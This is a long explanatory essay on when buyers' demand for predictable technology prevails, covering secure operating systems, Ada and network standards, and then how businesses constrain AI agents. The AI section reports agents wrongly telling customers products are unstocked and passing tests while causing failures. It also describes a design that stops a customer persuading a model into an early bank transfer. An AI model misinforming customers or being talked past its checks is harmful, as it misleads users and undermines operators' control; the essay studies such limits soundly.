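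Digital's engineers built a kernel that made one VAX behave like several separate computers. Each of these virtual machines ran its own copy of VMS or Digital's version of Unix. A customer could keep secret work in one and unclassified work in another. If an intruder took control of the operating system in one virtual machine, the others would be safe unless they shared a disk with it.

The kernel was no longer very small, with almost 50,000 executable statements. Digital never completed the formal specification, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long. Digital protected the work from sabotage by keeping the development computer in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. The kernel was fast enough for everyday use, and about 40 engineers and managers typically used it each day to develop the kernel itself.

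Digital had a working prototype of the kernel by 1984 but did not begin full field tests with outside users until late 1989. By then, the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Potential customers also criticised the lack of Ethernet support, which the engineers had left out to save time. Many customers were replacing shared computers with workstations, so fewer of them had the problem the kernel solved.

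Digital cancelled the project in 1990. The developers considered the field test highly successful and thought the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and some of them believed there were enough potential users. Steven Lipner, the manager who made the decision and later wrote the history of the Orange Book, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that "there was not a sufficient market". Digital had plans to add the missing features, but he doubted that sales would ever cover the cost, and he thought cancelling the kernel was better business than selling it at a loss.

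The two accounts are compatible, because a product can have enthusiastic users and still lose money. Lipner was defending his own decision, but he was not sceptical of secure systems. He had worked on the Air Force's security problem at MITRE, served on the Anderson panel and reviewed drafts of the Orange Book. The field test showed that the kernel worked but gave little indication of how many customers would have paid for it. Honeywell's experience is better evidence of demand.

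### Fewer than 30 sales

Honeywell's SCOMP received the first A1 rating, in 1985. The original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even, according to C. Bonneau, whom MacKenzie and Pottinger interviewed. When Honeywell redesigned it for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell stopped the formal proofs and aimed for B3. The main difference between the two classes was the proof, so the estimate suggests that very few customers would have chosen a product because it had one.

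Slow evaluations contributed to the poor sales. The Orange Book's wording was often ambiguous, and Schaefer recalls that deciding what a requirement meant could take weeks, months or even years. These decisions also tended to add requirements. Some suppliers gave up because their hardware became obsolete during evaluation. Products that did pass were expensive and outdated, so agencies were tempted to buy cheaper, newer systems with less security. Bonneau says agencies asked for strong security in their requests for proposals, then waived or weakened the requirement. Suppliers had to recover their costs from the few remaining sales, which kept prices high and made the next agency more likely to relax its requirements too.

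The government's rules on competition made it harder to reward the first supplier to comply. After Multics received its B2 rating, the Air Force tried to specify B2 or an equivalent in a purchase. A procurement officer refused because no other product could qualify in time, which made the requirement anticompetitive.

Some agencies asked for more security than they needed. Schaefer mentions customers who specified A1 when B1 would have been enough, and at least one who demanded A2. So written requirements were a poor guide to what agencies needed or would pay for.

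The Air Force had paid high prices for Minuteman's first integrated circuits, but the NSA staff who wrote the Orange Book were mostly setting terms for other agencies' purchases. According to Schaefer, even the director and most of the office chiefs at their own evaluation centre would not use any commercial product on its list of the products it had evaluated, including the centre's Multics computer.

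*NetTop 8 Years Later*, an account of a later NSA security project, reports that even the national security community could not resist the features and lower cost of commercial technology, despite repeated warnings about security. It also says the government market was "far too small" to influence successful suppliers.

The government also made the market smaller. It placed strict export controls on operating systems rated B3 or A1, partly because foreign governments could use them to hinder American intelligence gathering. Digital's developers thought the controls would probably have prevented many sales, even to close NATO allies. Cuts in defence spending after the Cold War put more pressure on expensive systems, but SCOMP had already sold poorly in the 1980s.

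### Security that got in the way

Apart from price and delay, many customers did not want the kind of security that the higher classes required. Strict rules had already frustrated users of an earlier system, ADEPT-50, which the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. The system gave each new file the highest security level of anything the user had opened in that session, and limited access to people who were allowed to see all of those files. Users often found that nobody else could open their work, and sometimes they could not reopen it themselves.

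The Naval Research Laboratory later studied military email and found that a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model was almost unusable for it. An officer who has read a secret report might want to copy one harmless sentence into an unclassified message. The computer cannot determine whether the sentence is harmless, so it must block the copy or rely on an exception. Too many exceptions undermine the guarantee the buyer is paying for.

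The rules worked better when information needed to flow in only one direction. At the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon, programmers with Secret clearance wrote models that analysts then applied to Top Secret data. Lipner cites informal reports that the controls were useful there.

Banks worried more about someone altering an account than about someone reading it, and they had no system of military clearances. Companies and civilian agencies also thought they faced less dangerous attackers than the military did. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use the mandatory labels, so suppliers could not spread the cost of A1 across a larger market. It is hard to say how much better a cheap A1 system delivered on time would have sold, but these customers would still have had little use for its main function.

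### The Ada mandate

The Defense Department had a similar experience with Ada, a programming language it sponsored in the 1970s. The department's projects used hundreds of languages and dialects, which made software expensive to maintain, and it intended Ada to replace many of them. Ada's strict rules also let a compiler, which translates code for the computer, catch many mistakes before the software ran. In 1987 the department required Ada for most new military software, and Congress later wrote a similar requirement into law.

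Project managers could apply for waivers from the Ada requirement. Early Ada compilers were slow and expensive, and most commercial programmers learned other languages, such as C. A National Research Council committee recommended keeping the requirement for custom combat software and dropping it elsewhere, but the Defense Department abandoned it in 1997.

Ada was still more successful than the A1 systems. Many weapons programmes used it, and Boeing made it the preferred language for the 777, although the military mandate did not apply to airliners. Some buyers with safety-critical software therefore wanted Ada, but too few to make it a standard language for ordinary business software.

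### Later buyers of verified kernels

BAE Systems was still selling a descendant of SCOMP in 2014. Digital's virtual machines also still interested engineers, and *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) covers the project's lessons on access control, layering and verification.

Aircraft makers became some of the best customers for newer kernels. In 2008 Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, named after a version of the aviation software standard DO-178, passed a very demanding security evaluation under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book. It already had a market because it kept programs in separate partitions on shared aircraft computers. Military aircraft such as the F-35 use it. Green Hills could sell the same separation for both safety and security, so it had more ways to recover the cost of the assurance.

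In 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, followed its specification. This was much of what the Orange Book had envisioned for A2. seL4 was less than a fifth of the size of Digital's kernel and left most functions to programs outside it. Boeing used it on an experimental unmanned helicopter in a US research programme, and the Chinese carmaker NIO later built part of its vehicle operating system on it. Kernels like seL4 mainly keep programs apart inside a product, so a driver or pilot never has to decide which security label to put on a message.

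## What separates the cases where demand prevailed

The US military paid for Minuteman's reliable parts but seldom bought the secure operating systems it had asked for, so demand can fail even when a powerful buyer sets strict requirements. The table compares the seven cases on six conditions that might explain why demand prevailed in some and not in others. The rows for networks and operating systems describe the losing technologies, token bus and the A1 systems. Some entries are judgements, and "by law" means that regulation, not buyers, met the condition.

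| Predictable design | Outcome | Buyer bears cost of failure | Can check before purchase | Few or coordinated buyers | Refuse the alternative | Close in price and performance | No mass-market rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar transistors | Won outright | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programmable controllers | Won outright | Yes | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes | At first |
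| Fixed schedules on airliners | Shared computers won, with constraints | Partly | Yes | Yes | By law | Yes | Yes |
| Database transactions | Kept their place, and rivals added them | Yes | Partly | No | Some did | Increasingly | Yes |
| Explainable credit models | Scorecards lasted, and newer models were constrained | By law | Yes | By law | By law | Yes | Yes |
| Token-bus networks | Lost to Ethernet, which engineers later constrained | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
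| A1 operating systems | Requested but seldom bought | Partly | Yes | On paper | No | No | No |

### Three outcomes

Planar transistors and programmable controllers were each the more predictable choice from the start, and each became the normal way to build the product.

More often, a general-purpose design won and engineers then restricted it. Airliners moved to shared computers with partitions, suppliers to lenders limited what a neural network could learn, and aircraft makers added timing rules to Ethernet. Databases partly fit this pattern. Banks never gave up transactions, but DynamoDB and MongoDB attracted customers first and extended their transaction support later.

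Restriction is easiest when engineers can enforce it from outside the part they do not trust. An aircraft's network switch discards excess frames whatever the sending computer is doing, and a timer takes the processor away from a stuck program whatever the cause. The Orange Book's classes C2 and A1 had the same author and the same intended customers. Many suppliers met C2 by adding to systems they already sold, while A1 usually needed a new architecture, which found hardly any buyers. The need for a new architecture was not the only difference, since C2 was also much cheaper to meet.

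In the remaining outcome, buyers state a demand but do not pay for it. Agencies specified secure systems and then waived the requirement, and some large companies apparently put token bus on their checklists without installing it. A requirement is easy to write, so it is weak evidence of demand until a buyer turns down a cheaper product because of it.

### What the successes share

In every case where predictability prevailed, at least some buyers or a regulator refused to accept a product without it, and the predictable design was close enough in price and performance to do the job. The other four conditions were either missing from some of the successes or also present in the failures.

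Saying that a design prevailed because buyers refused the alternatives is slightly circular, since any design will do well if buyers reject everything else. The explanation is more informative when buyers refused early and gave something up by doing so. Autonetics insisted on planar transistors while several companies were selling mesa transistors at competitive prices. Agencies that needed secure computers had a similar choice but bought the cheaper product.

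How close the price has to be depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the predictable product costs c more, reduces the chance of a failure by d, and each failure costs L. The extra expense is worthwhile if

d × L > c

A one-hour stoppage on a General Motors line cost $96,000, at $1,600 a minute, so a controller that cost $3,500 more than its rival was worth buying if it reduced the chance of one such stoppage by 4 percentage points. An agency considering an A1 system knew the extra cost, but it could only guess how much the system would reduce the chance of a leak and how large the loss from a leak would be, because a leak of secrets may never come to light.

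It also matters whether the organisation that pays the cost c is the one that suffers the loss L. In the Minuteman and General Motors cases, the same organisation did both. Staff at the National Security Agency wrote the Orange Book, but other agencies had to pay. Credit scoring is the exception among the successes, because the lender buys the model but the applicant suffers from an unexplained refusal. The law dealt with this by making the lender liable.

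Coordination among buyers seems to have mattered less than their share of the market. Thousands of businesses adopted transactions without organising, while General Motors' coalition of large manufacturers failed. In *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, Mowery (2011) reports that the US government's share of integrated-circuit sales had fallen to 10% by 1978. Two years later, the Defense Department started a programme to obtain faster chips that could withstand military conditions. It planned to spend a little over $200 million over six years, but spent nearly $900 million over ten and still missed the programme's objectives.

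Programming languages followed the same pattern. When the department was a very large customer for custom software, it required the computers it bought to support COBOL, a language for business programs, and COBOL spread widely. By the time it promoted Ada, commercial customers had become much more important. Ada did worse partly because of this shift, but Mowery also blames the difficulty of fitting it into the huge stock of existing military software.

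### Quality that buyers cannot see

A buyer who cannot tell a reliable product from an unreliable one has little reason to pay extra. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, uses second-hand cars to show how such a market can fail. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only the owner knows a car's quality. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. The same problem arises at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

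Mesa transistors posed a similar problem because their faults were hidden inside a sealed can. Autonetics and Hydra-Matic could check their suppliers' products themselves. Buyers who cannot do that can rely on someone else's certificate. Akerlof gives the example of schools, which certify abilities that an employer cannot see, and adds that the certifier must be credible.

Hidden quality does not explain why secure operating systems failed. Honeywell's SCOMP had the government's highest security rating but sold poorly. In the hidden-quality model, buyers want quality and lack only information about it. Most of Honeywell's potential customers could look up the rating but did not want to pay for what it certified. All seven cases had some way to check quality, so having one may be necessary, but it does not separate the successes from the failures.

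The usual objection to the model, that owners of good cars can prove their quality, applies less to security because Orange Book evaluations took so long. The objection assumes that proof takes no time or money. In that case, owners of cars better than the average of 1 will provide it. Buyers will then assume that the remaining cars have an average quality of 0.5, so owners of cars above 0.5 will prove theirs too, and so on until only the worst are left.

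### Rivals that get better with every sale

A rival with a larger market can become cheaper much faster. Mowery cites an estimate that every doubling of total output cut the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20% to 30%. Ten times the output is about 3.3 doublings, so at that rate, if two products start at the same cost and one sells ten times as many units, the other will end up costing two to three times as much to make. Customers for the less popular product would have to value its predictability very highly.

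Popularity can also make a product more useful. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models buyers who arrive one after another and choose between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. In the version in Puffert's *Path dependence*, a buyer's favourite technology starts out worth 10 points and the other 8, and each gains a point for every ten people who have adopted it. Once one technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, even buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, and the market is locked in.

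Arthur's two kinds of buyer are equally common and arrive in random order, so chance decides the winner. Token bus had worse prospects. Suppose nine buyers in ten are offices that prefer Ethernet and the tenth is a factory that prefers token bus. Ethernet's lead grows by 8 with every ten buyers, and factories start switching to Ethernet after about 25 buyers. If guaranteed timing is worth 10 extra points to a factory instead of 2, they start switching after about 125. As long as every new adopter keeps adding value, a stronger preference only delays the switch.

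*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) points out that expectations can make this worse. A plant manager who thinks everyone will end up with Ethernet has a reason to buy it now.

The personal computer is an exception. It sold in far greater numbers than the programmable controller, yet heavy industry mostly kept its controllers. One likely reason is that selling more office computers did little to make their timing consistent. If a factory gave popularity at most 5 points and consistent timing 10, for example, no sales lead would be large enough to make it switch. A mass-market rival is therefore most likely to win over cautious buyers when its growth improves what they care about, or lowers its price enough that engineers can afford to add what is missing.

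Arthur's main critics, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argue that a market will seldom settle on an inferior technology if people can foresee the result and coordinate. According to Puffert, they suggest that the owner of the better technology could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. General Motors' coalition was coordinated and had suppliers willing to invest tens of millions of dollars, but it still lost. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that token bus was not better once its cost was included. Puffert's answer to the general criticism is that people rarely know the future benefits of a new technology. In the early 1980s, a factory manager could hardly have known that switches would later remove Ethernet's collisions.

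### When reliability decides a purchase

The "buying hierarchy" is a theory about when customers start to care about reliability. *Patterns in the evolution of product competition* (Christensen, 1997) found a common sequence in hydraulic excavators, disk drives, executive education and diabetes care. Suppliers first competed on functionality. When several products did more than most customers needed, competition shifted to reliability. When several were reliable enough, it shifted to convenience, and finally to price.

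The choice of a controller at Hydra-Matic fits the theory quite well. The PDP-14 was already reliable enough, so the staff could turn to convenience. Ethernet also fits, since it offered cheap, fast connections long before it offered guaranteed timing. Government agencies buying shared computers preferred newer features and lower prices, although the theory predicts that they would pay for better security once the machines were powerful enough. In the Minuteman program, the Air Force moved in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, starting with proven transistors and then accepting largely untried integrated circuits.

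Regulation also changes the order. An airliner's software must meet its safety requirements before the first sale, however much airlines would like more functions.

The theory depends on products improving faster than customers' needs grow, and there is evidence against that. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* describes a survey of experts on 77 cases from two of Christensen's books. In 60 of them, the experts did not think established companies were offering more than customers needed. With local area networks, for example, customers kept finding uses for the extra speed. The survey tested Christensen's broader theory of how newcomers overtake established companies, so it is only indirect evidence about the buying hierarchy.

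Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, adds that customers often weigh many qualities together, as a car buyer may do with speed, safety, fuel and price, rather than considering them in a fixed order. It is also hard to predict when a product will become good enough. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* notes that in January 2006 Christensen expected Apple's success with the iPod to end soon, because he thought closely integrated products win mainly while functionality and reliability are inadequate. But iPod sales kept rising for more than two years.

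### Whether demand was the cause

In the 1970s, several studies of companies concluded that market demand was the main force behind innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and found many of their conclusions seriously flawed or invalid. One problem was that the researchers used "demand" to cover many different influences. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, Mowery and Rosenberg also criticised the studies for selecting cases by their outcome and for treating the spread of an invention as if it were the invention itself.

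"Predictability" could easily become just as vague. Hydra-Matic's engineers liked familiar drawings, Google's programmers wanted less work, and airlines wanted fewer cancelled flights. If all of these count as demand for predictability, that demand will appear to have prevailed in almost every case.

In most of the cases, buyers had more influence over which design spread than over what engineers invented. Jean Hoerni wrote down the planar idea before Fairchild had a customer, and Autonetics later chose the planar design over the mesa design. Network switches and faster storage also had many uses besides guaranteed timing and transactions. The controller is a partial exception, because machine-tool builders' comments led Bedford to choose ladder diagrams.

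Later research gives mixed support to the idea that demand produces inventions. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2021) studied 307 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012. It found that industries grew faster and patented more when their suppliers' technology advanced, but found no similar support for an effect of customers' demand. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) found that highly cited patents in wind power fell sharply just as government policy was creating a multibillion-dollar market. *The role of demand in fostering product vs process innovation*, however, found that a company's past sales encouraged new products more than new production methods.

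Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, consider the research inconclusive and attribute much of the dispute to differences in definitions and methods. The same criticism fairly applies to Mowery and Rosenberg's review, which showed that the evidence for demand was poor but not that demand was unimportant. Mowery and Rosenberg themselves thought both demand and technology mattered. None of these studies tests the narrower question of whether buyers can decide which of several existing designs prevails.

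The seven historical cases cannot settle that question either. They are all well known, so they probably overrepresent designs that succeeded or failed spectacularly. If customers asked for a predictable product and no supplier ever built it, there may be little record of the request. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of them. Refusal and a competitive price also tend to occur together, because buyers can more easily turn down an alternative when the product they prefer is affordable, so it is hard to say which matters more.

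Several winning designs also had a cost advantage. Programmable controllers were cheaper than minicomputers, and shared airliner computers saved weight and maintenance. In aviation and lending, buyers might have accepted less predictable designs if the law had let them. The best evidence of demand for predictability therefore comes from buyers who gave something up for it without a regulator requiring them to, such as the factories that kept relays for their most critical circuits and the Google teams that accepted a slow database.

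## AI agents: what business buyers ask for and what they deploy

Businesses that deploy AI agents often limit what the agents may do, even when less restricted ones could do more. They buy models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but usually build the agents themselves, so they can get predictability either by choosing a more predictable model or by surrounding an unpredictable one with ordinary software and human reviewers. So far they have mostly relied on the software and reviewers.

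### What teams put into service in 2025

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They then focused on the 86 responses that described a system in regular use or on trial with real users.

Sixty-eight percent of these systems carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of steps in advance. One medical system, for example, always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides only how to carry out each step, so many of these "agents" are closer to workflows. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment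 with strict automatic checks before any change reached a working system.

Teams also restrict what an agent can access or change. One agent that investigates software failures can read the company's systems but not change them, so it writes a report for an engineer. Another has only the access rights of the employee using it. About half of the systems serve the company's own staff. Teams told the interviewers they start with internal systems because mistakes do less harm and an expert is nearby.

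In the study, 74% of the systems use people to check the results, and 52% use a second language model as a judge. The study describes the 74% as depending mainly on human checking, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only how many use it.

These percentages come from fewer than 86 answers because every question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps and 31 answered the one about checking. Even in a random sample, the margins of error would be about 12 and 15 percentage points, and this sample was not random. The researchers began with teams they knew professionally, and advertised the survey at industry events, in a Berkeley online course and on social media. Company policy limited which teams could talk to them, and most of those teams were in the Americas. A team that tried a more independent agent and abandoned it would not appear among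 the 86. Pan and colleagues offer the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Regulation does not seem to be the main reason for the limits. When asked for their top priority, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which included reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Interviewed teams said they had given up some capability to keep their systems reliable, and they also pay for the reviewers' time to get predictable results.

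The limits may exist only because the models were not yet capable enough. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, after testing models on 150 tasks at a simulated online shop. In December 2025, the best model failed about 40% of them. Several models searched for products by "Vortex Labs", found none because the database spelled the brand as one word, and told the customer that the shop did not stock them. No sensible manager would let such an agent work alone, whether or not they valued predictability in general. If this explanation is right, teams should relax the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues think human review could instead remain as a deliberate part of the design.

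### A score for consistency

A buyer cannot tell from an accuracy figure whether an agent will fail on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a company's tasks. One always completes the same 80 out of every 100, so the company can learn which 20 to give to its staff. The other has an 80% chance of completing each task, so any task may fail on any day.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with a consistency score. If an agent completes a task with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the answer from 1 gives

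1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of this figure over all tasks. The agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. The other agent scores 1, because its p is either 1 or 0 on each task. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so a buyer needs to look at accuracy as well as the score.

The researchers ran each task only five times, which slightly inflates an erratic agent's score. If p, the chance of success, is 0.8 for every task, five runs will give an average score of about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because the agent will succeed at some tasks all five times by luck.

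Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. All had low outcome consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

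After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The newer models' ratings matched their overall success rates more closely, but on the general-assistant tasks the ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is well calibrated, but a supervisor cannot use its ratings to find the fifth of the work that failed.

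The study is limited because it used one software set-up for each group of tasks and only 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers had dropped the other 24 because an earlier review had found errors in them.

### Newer models and repeated tries

Larger tests have since covered newer models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding an order. An agent passed only if the company's records ended up correct, with no unwanted changes. The last column below shows how many of a model's successes came from tasks it never failed.

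| Model | Success on one try | Success on all 20 tries | Successes from tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 tries on nearly half of the tasks because its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have done so on only about 1 task in 3,500. A company that sees Claude Opus 5 complete a task once therefore has fairly good reason to expect it to do so again. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but a single success from it is much weaker evidence that it will succeed again.

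Many of the failed runs ended without an error message, after the agent had made a valid change to the records. A company that checked only for crashes or rejected commands would have missed them.

Wan and colleagues also found that models differ more in how consistently they succeed than in whether they can succeed at all. They ran 19 models five times on each task. The models' scores differed by seven percentage points when one success in five was enough, but by 44 when all five tries had to succeed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that results varied between runs on 18% to 46% of repeated tasks, depending on the model. One agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, a difference that a single run per task cannot show.

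AI models are less consistent on easy questions than their single-try scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The test uses only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. It also tests single answers, not agents that carry out a series of actions.

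Some authors want buyers to turn such measurements into purchase conditions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that companies set minimum scores and then run each test repeatedly. It also recommends keeping the scores separate, because a combined score could hide a serious weakness. As with secure operating systems, the minimums will have little effect if buyers waive them.

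### How Agent Script divides the work

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, shows how a supplier can respond to this kind of demand. In the original version of Agentforce, its system for building agents, the language model decided what to do at every step. A business could write an instruction such as "always check the balance first", but the model might not follow it. Even a simple conversation needed at least three calls to the model.

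Agent Script lets a business write some of an agent's behaviour as code. In an example weather agent from *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025), the script takes the city and country from saved values and leaves the number of days open. Winkelmeyer announced Agent Script as a pilot in October 2025, with a public test version to follow in November. The new Agentforce became generally available in February 2026.

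Salesforce's software translates the script into a graph of steps, which a program called the Atlas Reasoning Engine then follows. The engine calls the model when a step has instructions in ordinary language, but not when the step contains only code. Calculations, database look-ups, if-then rules and moves between steps can all run as code. The model interprets requests, chooses among the actions available to it and writes replies.

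Salesforce illustrates this with a bank transfer. The variable validation_passed starts as false, and the transfer action stays off the model's list of tools until the variable becomes true. Suppose a customer wants to move $900 from an account that holds $650, and the bank's limit is $1,000. The amounts are invented, but the checks follow Salesforce's example.

| Step | Handled by | Transfer action |
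|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | Model | Unavailable |
| Check that both accounts are present and the amount is positive | Code | Unavailable |
| Compare $900 with the $1,000 limit | Code | Unavailable |
| Fetch the balance and calculate the $250 shortfall | Code | Unavailable |
| Explain the problem and offer to transfer $650 | Model, using figures from the code | Unavailable |
| Repeat the checks after the customer agrees to $650 | Code | Available |
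| Choose the transfer action | Model | Available |
| Make the transfer with the saved accounts and amount | Code | Closed again by the script |

A persuasive customer cannot talk the model into making the transfer early, because the model has no way to start it. This protects better than an instruction does, and it works with any model. But it covers only what the code checks. If the model misunderstands the customer and saves a valid but wrong account, the transfer will pass every check. Database transactions have the same limitation.

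The business also has to write the script correctly. Salesforce warns that the platform does not remove an action after the model has used it. If the script leaves validation_passed as true and the instructions are unclear, the model may call the same action repeatedly. The last row of the table therefore depends on the author remembering to include a line that resets the variable. Letting the model set the variable also brings back the uncertainty that the script was meant to remove.

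Some code in the script may run more than once or not at all, which a reader might not expect. Code placed before the model's turn runs again after every action, so a command there to charge a fee could charge it twice. Code placed after the model's turn does not run if the model has chosen an action whose result goes straight to the customer. Both rules are documented, and a careful programmer can allow for them, but they make the script harder to check than a ladder diagram.

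The evidence that customers wanted Agent Script comes mainly from Salesforce, which sells it. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan interviewed Salesforce executive Madhav Thattai, who said the company changed direction as customers moved from trials to everyday use. In financial services or healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay". He denied that Salesforce had lost trust in language models, although another executive had reportedly said the company trusted them more a year earlier. Morgan also reports Salesforce's figure of more than 18,500 customers adopting or deploying Agentforce, but this covers the whole product, so it is weak evidence of demand for Agent Script.

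Salesforce says the new design makes agents more reliable and easier to audit, but it has not published a comparison of the old and new versions on the same tasks. Cost is another plausible reason for the change. Running a step as code avoids a call to the model, which makes the agent cheaper and faster even for customers who do not mind some variation.

Workflows with fixed steps suit common requests better than rare ones. In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent which improvises a plan in seconds skips the design and testing that ordinary software receives. They propose a shared store of tested workflows, so that many users share the cost. A workflow that costs $20,000 to build and test adds 2 cents per request if it handles a million requests, but $200 per request if it handles only a hundred.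 The proposal is still a hypothesis, and Geambasu and colleagues acknowledge that a workflow can handle fewer requests the more tightly it fixes the steps.

### Fixed versions, fixed formats and repeatable answers

Some buyers keep using an old model after a better one comes out. Pan and colleagues found that teams adjust their instructions, tests and surrounding software to one model's habits, and a newer model can break the agent they have built. Some therefore run old and new versions side by side. Keeping the old model is good evidence that buyers value predictable behaviour, since they forgo an improvement to do so. They must also be doing it partly to avoid the work of rewriting the agent.

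Suppliers can also make a model's answer fit a set format, such as a form with a date and an amount. Salesforce still counts this as a call to the model. The format ensures that the next program can read the answer, but the amount may be wrong.

To make answers repeatable, the supplier has to change how it runs the model. Rabanser and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, to zero wherever they could. The results still varied, partly because other customers' requests can cause rounding differences. For reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, they had to use the suppliers' default settings because customers could not change the temperature.

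Even perfect repeatability would not be enough for buyers, because customers rarely phrase a request in exactly the same way. One may write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed widely in how well they handled such rewording, which markedly reduced several models' accuracy on the general-assistant tasks. Most models handled broken tools and error messages better than rewording.

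### Coding agents and the value of a second try

Programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants even though the tools are not fully reliable. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to human review of the code before it takes effect, which means a bad suggestion is usually only an annoyance. Pan and colleagues add that code is unusually easy to check. A computer can compile and test it within minutes, whereas a team that automates insurance paperwork may not learn of a mistake until a patient's approval is late.

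Good tests reduce the need for an agent to be consistent. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a problem and the tests catch every failure, five independent tries will produce at least one working solution 97% of the time. The buyer then has reason to prefer the agent that can solve the most problems at least once, even if it is erratic.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks in unfamiliar software, running each task five times. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A company that can check several attempts would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, while one that needs the first attempt to be right would do better with GPT-6 Astra.

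The same test shows how an average can mislead a buyer. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more from run to run than any other model's, but the better and worse results cancelled out, so its overall score varied the least.

Automatic tests miss some failures. In an August 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release reported that, within the previous year, at least one agent that had passed its tests caused a failure customers noticed.

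### What buyers said in 2026

That survey, reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), also asked whether organisations would let agents change software or systems in everyday use after automatic checks but without human approval. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

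The fall probably overstates how sharply buyers turned towards caution. The two surveys had different participants, all of them VentureBeat readers or panel members who chose to take part. August's 140 respondents also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, although the share fell among those people too, from 88% to 61%. Between the two surveys, reported use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies seldom change their software that quickly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. However, the 56% includes plans, which can change faster than practice.

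Of all 140 respondents in August, 27% said their organisations already let agents make some low-risk changes without human review. Another 20% were working towards this, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future and 16% did not deploy autonomous agents. Organisations that allowed unreviewed changes generally did so only for particular agents or changes.

Another VentureBeat survey, of 107 enterprises, asked about the software that coordinates agents. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports the main considerations when they bought it:

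| Main consideration | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Flexibility | 29% |
| Security and permissions | 17% |
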